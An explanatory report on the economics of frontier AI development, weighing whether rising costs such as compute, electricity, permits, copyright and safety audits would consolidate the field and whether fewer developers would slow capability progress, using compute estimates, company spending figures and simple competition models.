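# Whether higher costs would consolidate frontier AI development, and whether fewer developers would slow it

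## What frontier AI costs to develop and what could raise the cost

Frontier AI development is the training of general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, and an organisation that does it is a frontier developer. It requires very large numbers of specialised chips, electricity, training data and researchers whom several rich companies are trying to hire. The largest developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it. More expensive electricity, slower permits, copyright payments, liability for harm and mandatory safety audits could all raise this cost.

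### The developers and their computing capacity

Five American developers have the most computing capacity ("compute"), according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of the company that owns Facebook; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch also counts as frontier developers those with fewer chips whose models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. These probably include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai.

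Whether Chinese developers belong on the list depends on how far behind the leaders a frontier developer can be. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities and matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters are published so that others can run and adapt them. The commercial gap is wider, with China's six leading AI firms together earning about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A strict count of the frontier gives five developers and a generous one perhaps nine or ten, so any claim that the field has shrunk needs to state which count it uses.

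Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of the American five in December 2025. The medians and intervals below are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform the same number of operations per second. The last column divides each median by the sum of the five medians.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
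|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The intervals for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. None of them dominated, as the largest had less than three times the capacity of the smallest. The order may have changed during 2026, since Anthropic has been buying capacity quickly and SpaceX has begun renting some of its own to Anthropic and Google.

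Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the total, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers and investors, and could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

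### Where the money goes

Compute accounts for most of the cost of developing frontier AI. Anthropic's accounts are the clearest recent evidence. Forlini puts its compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.6 billion, the company's largest operating expense. That was a little over half of the quarter's total operating expenses, which were $10.6 billion according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In the third quarter the total rose to $17.5 billion, including nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges, compute and infrastructure made up almost two-thirds of the total.

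Developers use some of their compute for research and development, which produces the next model, and some for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI separated the two for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports published before its own filing, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative.

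| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Z.ai spent nearly all of its compute budget on developing models rather than running them for users. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. A cost that rises with use would add little to the expenses of a developer with few customers, though that developer would also have little revenue to cover it.

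The research share covers more than the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, developers experiment at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the research compute spending went to final runs. At OpenAI in 2024 it was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, though both spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. With only three companies and wide error bars, the exact percentages deserve little trust, but in all three estimates exploration cost several times as much as the final runs.

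Staff, power and data make up the rest. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts hardware at 47–67% of the cost of developing an older generation of models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, with research staff at 29–49% (including equity) and energy at 2–6%. Those figures exclude the cost of serving the models. On the same basis, staff and everything else came to about 41% of Anthropic's 2025 spending, so the proportions may not have changed much.

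AI companies use a lot of energy, but it is a small part of their costs because chips are so expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

None of these breakdowns lists data separately. They count synthetic data as compute, and licences and legal bills as "other". The largest known data cost is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a settlement over pirated books it had used in training, which equals about 15% of everything the company spent in 2025. The settlement figure comes from BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*.

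### How fast the bill has grown

Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and they expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, in 2023 dollars, in *The price of the frontier*. The most expensive run in the data cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Over a little more than three years, that is about a doubling each year, somewhat slower than the earlier trend. The estimates are uncertain, and the data include only models whose cost Epoch could estimate, so a more expensive run may be missing.

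Total compute spending has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that it spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent more than that in the third quarter alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some of this spending goes to serving a growing number of customers, and some goes to experiments. A newcomer who looked only at the price of the final training run would badly underestimate what the leaders spend to keep their position.

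### Fixed, marginal and sunk costs

How a cost increase affects developers of different sizes depends on what kind of cost it is. Economists use three terms here.

A fixed cost stays the same however much computing a developer does or however much it sells. For example, an auditor charges about the same for an annual safety audit whether the model answers a million questions a day or a billion. A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, such as another chip-hour rented to answer more questions. A sunk cost is spending that the developer cannot recover if it leaves the field, such as the cost of the chip-hours used in a finished training run. Spending on chips is not entirely sunk, because the developer can sell them second-hand.

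A developer deciding whether to continue can ignore its sunk costs because the money is already spent, but a newcomer has yet to spend that money and must expect to earn it back. Large sunk costs are therefore a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or condition that keeps new developers from competing with established ones.

Chips that a developer has committed to pay for years ahead are effectively a fixed cost until the contract ends. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), but its customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Extra capacity bought at short notice is still a marginal cost, and an expensive one. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0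 billion on short-term compute, which the company says costs significantly more than the same compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026).

### The cost increases under discussion

| Cost increase | What makes the bill larger | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | Every chip-hour | Marginal |
| Permits for data centres and power lines | Each new site, and each month of waiting | Fixed for each site, and sunk once paid |
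| Copyright: settlement for past copying | Nothing further | Sunk |
| Copyright: flat licence fee | Nothing, within the licence | Fixed |
| Copyright: royalty on sales | Every sale | Marginal |
| Liability for harm | Damages grow with use; the legal team mostly does not | Marginal, with a fixed part |
| Safety audits | Little beyond the number of audits | Fixed |

Higher electricity prices would add less to the cost of frontier AI than people might expect from the public argument over data centres. If the owner of the one-gigawatt data centre writes off the $38 billion evenly over five years, that comes to $7.6 billion a year, and operating expenses of $0.9 billion bring the yearly cost to $8.5 billion. Even if those operating expenses were all for electricity, doubling its price would add only about 11% to the yearly cost. Chip prices have a much larger effect on the same marginal cost,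 and memory already accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Permit delays matter more than permit fees. On the same five-year assumption, a finished one-gigawatt site wastes over $600 million for each month it sits idle waiting for permission to connect to the grid. A developer that already has other sites can keep working in the meantime, unlike one waiting for its first.

It is hard to predict how copyright will affect developers' costs because that depends on what courts and legislatures decide. A settlement for past copying doesn't directly raise anyone's future costs, though it shows other developers what they would pay for the same conduct. Small and large developers would pay the same flat fee for a library of books, but a developer with few sales would pay little under a royalty on sales.

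Audits are the clearest example of a cost that adds proportionally more to a smaller developer's spending. A hypothetical audit bill of $10 million a year would have added about 1.6% to Z.ai's spending at its 2025 rate and about 0.1% to Anthropic's.

### Two questions

The first question is whether a cost increase would cause consolidation, meaning a fall in the number of independent frontier developers through exit, merger or purchase. Fixed and sunk costs are more likely to cause this than marginal costs, for the reasons above, but a marginal cost could also cause it if it fell on a developer already short of money.

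The second question is whether having fewer developers would reduce the pace, meaning how fast the capability of the best models improves over calendar time. It might, if the remaining developers found it easier to agree to slow down, or felt less need to race, meaning to move faster or do less safety work than they would choose if their rivals slowed too. Higher costs can also affect the pace without consolidation, since all developers may buy fewer chip-hours if they become more expensive.

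Higher costs could consolidate frontier AI development without slowing it. Suppose that SpaceXAI, which had about a tenth of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, stopped developing models. Its data centres would remain, and the other four developers might train on the same chips. SpaceX has already signed deals that give Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini. Even if all of SpaceXAI's chips went unused, the other four would make up the missing tenth in about a month if their compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch estimates for OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2025. The field would permanently lose a separate team trying its own ideas and arival that puts pressure on the others. The dispute over whether fewer developers would slow progress is largely about how much those two things contribute to the pace.

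## The view that higher costs remove small developers and spare the leaders

Many critics of AI safety rules, and many critics of large technology companies, expect higher costs to drive out small developers while the leaders pay and carry on. If they are right, higher costs would reduce the number of developers but barely slow frontier AI development.

The argument drew attention in 2026 because leading developers were asking for restraint. In July Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and by September he and several rival chief executives were backing a slower pace. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported that critics thought a slowdown "could consolidate the power of frontier labs" just as others were trying to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*,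 by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), mentions a similar warning, that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their rents (profits above what competition would allow). It cites the investor Ben Horowitz, who wants fewer rules for AI developers, and the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, who has campaigned for years for tougher action against technology monopolies.

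### Opponents of regulation

Andreessen and Horowitz co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech", their name for technology start-ups. In the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed the push to restrict open-source models and what would happen if a few frontier laboratories dominated AI. Horowitz considers open models critical for competition. His firm has money at stake, and in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Masnick (2026) argues that its concern for small companies is hollow because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

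Other opponents apply the argument to safety tests and to a proposed pause on AI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* grants that independent testing may sound logical but objects that "only deep-pocketed companies such as Anthropic would be able to afford it". Another opinion piece, The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, compares the pause to India's License Raj, a system of industrial permits. Big businesses survived that system by hiring lawyers and making friends in government, while small firms stayed small. The same piece would accept guardrails for the largest frontier models, a cost that would fall on the leaders.

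Some critics think the leading developers intend higher costs to remove smaller rivals. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Vice President JD Vance made a similar suggestion about AI companies in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Joe Lonsdale's criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he has invested in Anthropic and praises its performance. He warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*, 2026).

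The argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because an expensive rule costs a small developer the same whoever asked for it. Dickinson, a legal scholar, sees a recurring pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which new technology provokes fear, which leads to legislation that entrenches incumbents. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Chilson (2025) urged lawmakers to remove old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also attract lobbying from lawyers, media companies, universities and other groups whose income AI threatens. These groups would want rules that slow AI down, and if they captured the regulator, the leaders would be hurt too.

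### Opponents of monopoly

The other camp also expects small developers to disappear, but it wants more regulation. In a 2025 study in the journal Economic Policy, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra trace the problem to the technology's own costs. According to *AI monopolies*, the journal's summary of the study, they expect the market for the most advanced models to become extremely concentrated because training takes so much computing power and data. Data is particularly hard for late entrants to get. By one estimate, 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, while Google, Microsoft and Meta already held huge collections of their own. A newcomer would have to pay for material that established developers had collected when it was free.

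Korinek and Vipra also fear regulatory capture. In an earlier version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they wrote that developers might lobby for limits on computing power or for safety standards that make entry harder. To protect competition, they recommend antitrust scrutiny when large technology companies buy start-ups, and rules to stop a dominant provider from deciding arbitrarily who may use its models.

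In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that a financial crash could remove small developers without any new rule. He warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose barring model providers from using prices, speed or quality of service to hold back the start-ups that build on their models. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, objects to portraying regulation as an enemy of innovation. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argues that the industry's rival letters, one for open models and one for pacing, point toward the same future.

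Both camps agree that small developers are vulnerable, but they disagree about which costs threaten them. On the size of the costs alone, the opponents of monopoly have the better case. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and nobody has proposed a safety audit that costs anything close to that. The opponents of regulation can answer that a small extra cost may still put a developer out of business if it was barely breaking even.

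### How a cost increase reduces the number of developers

A fixed cost such as an audit raises a small developer's spending by a larger percentage than a big developer's, but it has to be large to threaten even a fairly small frontier developer. Compliance would have had to cost about $125 million a year to raise Z.ai's spending by a fifth from its early 2025 rate. That would have added 1.3% to Anthropic's spending in 2025.

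The Cournot model, a standard model of competition, links costs to the number of firms that can survive. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real market, that N identical developers each choose how much to sell, and the price falls as their combined sales rise. Each earns S/(N + 1)² before fixed costs, where S measures how profitable the market is. With two developers, each earns less than half of what a monopolist would, because they split the sales and the price is lower.

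Each developer must also pay a fixed cost F. They break even when S/(N + 1)² = F, so the number that can survive is

N = √(S/F) − 1,

rounded down to a whole number. With S = 100 and F = 4, the field has room for four. Raising F to 6.25 leaves room for three, and at about 11.1 only two can cover their costs.

A higher marginal cost can have the same effect, even if every developer faces the same increase. In this model, S is the square of the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the marginal cost of serving one more. Let the highest price be 20 and the marginal cost 10, so that S = 10² = 100. If the marginal cost rises by 20%, to 12, S falls to 8² = 64. With the fixed cost still at 4, the market now has room for only three developers.

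| Illustrative case | Marginal cost | S | F | Developers that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Higher fixed cost | 10 | 100 | 6.25 | 3 |
| Much higher fixed cost | 10 | 100 | 11.1 | 2 |
| Marginal cost up 20% | 12 | 64 | 4 | 3 |
| Marginal cost up 40% | 14 | 36 | 4 | 2 |

The rounding matters to the claim that higher costs benefit incumbents. At F = 4, the four developers only break even. If F rises to 4.1, they all lose money until one leaves. Each of the remaining three then earns 6.25 and pays 4.1, for a profit of 2.15, up from zero. A small rise in costs can therefore leave the survivors better off. If F reaches 6.25, they only break even again.

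The model assumes that all developers are identical, so it can show how many survive but not whether the small ones are those that leave. It also applies only if F is a cost that a developer avoids by leaving, such as an annual audit, because sunk costs give a developer no reason to leave.

### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a cost increase that it also pays. If its rivals' costs rise more than its own, the rivals sell less and the market price goes up. The company gains when the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. It doesn't need to drive anyone out or temporarily sell at a loss, as a company does when it tries to ruin a competitor with low prices.

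A well-known example is a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, in which a small coal company accused large producers and the miners' union of conspiring to impose high wages across the industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton of coal, so the same wage increase would have raised their costs less.

The four developers in the example above show how this would work in AI. Suppose a new rule adds 0.2 to the marginal cost of two large developers, which have automated their compliance, and 1 to the marginal cost of two small ones. The price rises from 12 to 12.48. Even before any developer leaves, each large one's earnings before fixed costs rise from 4 to 5.2. Each small one earns 2.2, which is too little to pay its fixed cost of 4.

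This is the mechanism behind Sacks's accusation, but it works only if costs rise less per unit of sales for the leaders than for small developers. Higher electricity prices don't obviously have that effect, since the leaders buy the most power. Safety rules might, if large developers can spread the work of compliance over more products.

### Costs that the leaders raise themselves

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) helps explain why a fast-growing market may still have room for only a few developers. Sutton distinguished sunk costs that a company must pay to enter a market, such as a basic factory, from those it chooses to increase to attract customers, such as advertising or research. A larger market has room for more companies when entry costs a set amount. But when companies choose how much to spend, the leaders respond to a larger market by spending more, and anyone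 who wants to compete with them must do the same. Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries.

In the illustrative model, suppose demand for AI grows until S reaches 400. If F stays at 4, the field has room for nine developers instead of four. If the leaders compete by spending more on research, and F rises to 16, the field still has room for only four. Frontier AI looks more like the second case. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling each year, far faster than the cost of audits could plausibly rise.

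Regulation matters less under Sutton's theory, because leaders may outspend small developers whether or not governments add to their costs. A rule that restrained the leaders' spending could even make it easier for others to keep up. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute suspects that the industry's dependence on very large models is no accident. The companies that dominated AI laboratories also ran cloud businesses, so they could bear the cost better than smaller competitors.

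In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled AI development as a contest in which every team pays for its own research, but only the winner receives the prize, which is whatever a developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. In their model, only the most competitive teams choose to enter. They concluded that the number of competing teams was unlikely ever to be very large, because artificial general intelligence would be so difficult to build.

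A simpler contest shows why weaker teams stay out. Suppose each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort. If two equally efficient leaders compete for a prize worth 100, each does best by spending 25. A third team will join only if a unit of research costs it less than twice what it costs the leaders. Above that, even its first unit would cost more than the added chance of winning is worth. If the price of research doubled for everyone, the same teams would enter and each would do half as much research. A cost increase would remove the weaker teams from this contest only if it raised their costs by a larger percentage than the leaders' or included a fixed charge for taking part.

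### What the leaders would lose

A leader that stays in the field may still slow down, because it can buy less computing with the same money. For example, if the price of computing rose by 20% and a developer kept to the spending it had planned for each date, it would get about 17% less computing than planned, since 1/1.2 is about 83%.

The delay depends on how fast the developer's computing was growing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, cites a 2024 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, making up the missing computing would take log(1.2)/log(4) of a year, or about seven weeks. At fivefold growth, it would take about six weeks.

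| Rise in the price of computing | Delay at threefold growth a year | At fourfold growth | At fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 weeks | 7 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 100% | 33 weeks | 26 weeks | 22 weeks |

A single price rise causes a fixed delay. After a 20% rise, the developer reaches each level of computing seven weeks late, and a year later it is still seven weeks late. If the price rose by a further 20% every year, the delay would keep growing, because computing would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. Doubling the price of electricity would add at most about 11% to the yearly cost of a data centre, a delay of about four weeks.

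The calculation treats a delay in computing as an equal delay in capability. That probably overstates the loss, because developers also improve their models by finding better methods. A leader could avoid the delay by increasing its budget.

The same arithmetic applies to small developers, which weakens the claim that a higher price of computing hurts them most. If a small developer's computing also grows fourfold a year, it is delayed by the same seven weeks and falls no further behind. If its computing only doubles each year, the delay is about 14 weeks. The gap widens only if the small developer's computing was already growing more slowly or it can't raise money as easily.

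Some people who worry about concentration would dispute that the leaders keep their pace. Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that competition gives established companies a reason to keep improving. If so, the leaders would face less pressure to improve once smaller rivals left, which could slow them beyond the few weeks they lost to higher prices.

### Who can absorb the cost, and who can pass it on

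The view holds only if the leaders can absorb higher costs. They could easily afford audits, but those without another large business might struggle to pay for more expensive computing. Rijo reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. A 20% rise in its compute and infrastructure costs would have added nearly $2 billion to that loss. Long-term contracts may protect it from higher prices for a while, but they also oblige it to keep paying if revenue disappoints. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. A large enough cost increase might therefore remove a leader without another large business before it removed a smaller developer with a rich parent company.

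Delays can hurt leaders too. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. In Ball's words, "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". His argument is most convincing when a rule delays one developer but not its competitors. If a rule delays them all equally, each model has about the same time on the market before a better one appears, though every developer has to finance its research for longer.

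The leaders' lobbying only partly fits the theory. Amodei has asked for mandatory tests, as the theory predicts. But Korinek and Vipra noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and others had pressed the European Union to regulate the companies that use general-purpose models instead of those that make them. Axios also reported that in July 2026 Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models. If strict rules for model makers reliably helped the leaders, more of them should have asked for such rules.

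The view also depends on small developers being unable to pass higher costs on to their customers. In the Cournot example, four developers facing the same increase in marginal cost raise the price by 80% of it. Customers bear most of the increase, but the developers still earn less, and one may have to leave the market. If the increase falls on only one developer, the price rises by 20% of it. A fixed cost doesn't raise the price until a developer leaves. A small developer is therefore most exposed to fixed costs and to rules that burden it more than they burden its competitors.

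Evidence from one marketplace suggests that customers choose small developers largely for their prices. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese open-source models carried more than 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. A year earlier, American models had carried about 70%. American firms were choosing the Chinese models task by task for their value for money. A Chinese developer that raised its prices alone would therefore risk losing customers, who can easily switch to another. A shared cost increase would be easier to pass on, particularly if the Chinese models remained much cheaper than the American ones.

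The same traffic figures show that small AI developers aren't always small companies. Xiaomi, a large maker of phones and cars, had the most-used model on the platform, and Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, was also near the top. Both could pay for an audit that might strain a company as small as MiniMax. Many American costs wouldn't affect the Chinese developers anyway, because higher electricity prices in Virginia or slower permits in Texas don't make it more expensive to train a model in China. The developers most at risk are independent ones that pay the same costs as the leaders but don't have comparable revenue or a rich owner.

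## The view that higher costs do not narrow the field

New developers have kept arriving despite the rapid growth in frontier spending since 2023. If higher costs drove small developers out, that growth should already have done so. According to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, 47 developers were making language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that many Chinese companies needed only six months to come close to the best open models, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success.

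People who think higher costs won't narrow the field point out that matching a capability costs far less than reaching it first. The cost of matching what the leader could do last year keeps falling, even as the leader's own costs keep rising. On this view, a cost increase delays newcomers a little but doesn't keep them out.

### Why catching up gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money becomes performance in two steps. A developer's investment i buys a number of calculations f_h(i), which depends on the price of chips. Its algorithms then turn those calculations into performance p:

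p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and algorithms both improve over time. The number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, halved every nine months because of better algorithms. Together, these rates would cut the cost of matching a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so matching a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 million next year and $8 million the year after. Language models may follow a different trend, but one early example is close to this rate. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

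At that rate, a 20% rise in the price of computing would delay a follower with a fixed budget by seven or eight weeks. Even a doubling would delay it by only six and a half months. The argument is weaker for fixed costs such as audits and legal teams, because better chips and algorithms don't make those cheaper.

Pilz and colleagues point out that the same improvements also help the leaders. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the "access effect"), but every budget also buys more performance than before (the "performance effect"), so the developer that spends the most stays ahead. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 3.6-fold a year, a follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leader stays about 22 months behind. The lead grows if the leader increases its spending faster than the follower or keeps its best methods secret. It shrinks on tasks where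 performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth paying for.

The best Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, but they are much less than 22 months behind. Either language models are becoming cheaper to train much faster than image classifiers did, or followers are getting help from the leaders' work.

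Published methods are one thing that helps developers catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Once developers know that an approach works, they can avoid paying to explore others that don't.

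Followers also find their own ways to use less compute. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who says Chinese developers made a roughly tenfold cut in the calculations in a model's attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to all the others. He thinks they did this because American export controls had left them short of chips. But the leaders can copy a published method as easily as anyone else, and then the gap in compute matters as much as before.

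### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A follower can also ask a stronger model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Developers loosely call this distillation. It helps followers more than leaders, because leaders have no stronger model to learn from.

How much compute a developer saves through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, depends on the skill. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it. One with about a fifth as many active parameters (the numbers in a model that it uses for each word) scored 93% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but 49% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72%. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times as much from its compute, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

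In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models against their terms of use. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Osmonbekov.

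The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. The word "core" is also hard to reconcile with how much MiniMax and Z.ai still spent on experiments, since they could have saved most of that money if copying had replaced research. Distillation probably explains part of why the lag is short, and the leaders could limit its effect by offering their strongest models only to selected customers.

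### How far behind the followers are

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and related data, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and DeepSeek.

| Models and test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best Chinese models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
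| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's chosen tests | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Best open-weight models, visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ so much because they come from different tests. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for.

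Press reports often give the gap between the US and China as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. When the best models are near the top score on a test, a few percentage points can represent many months of work.

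A lag in months can mean either how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. All the figures in the table measure the first. The second could be longer if export controls tighten or leaders restrict access to their models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months for such reasons.

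### What following costs

Developers that follow the leaders may need much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index in January 2026, after training that took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

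How much customers save with a Chinese model depends on which American model they would otherwise use. Osmonbekov cites the co-founder of a company that tracks business use of AI, who says Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found a much smaller saving. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

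The best-known figure for a follower's cost is the $5.576 million in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's official training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chip-hours are believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million from standard formulas. But the figure leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek's report says, earlier research and experiments.

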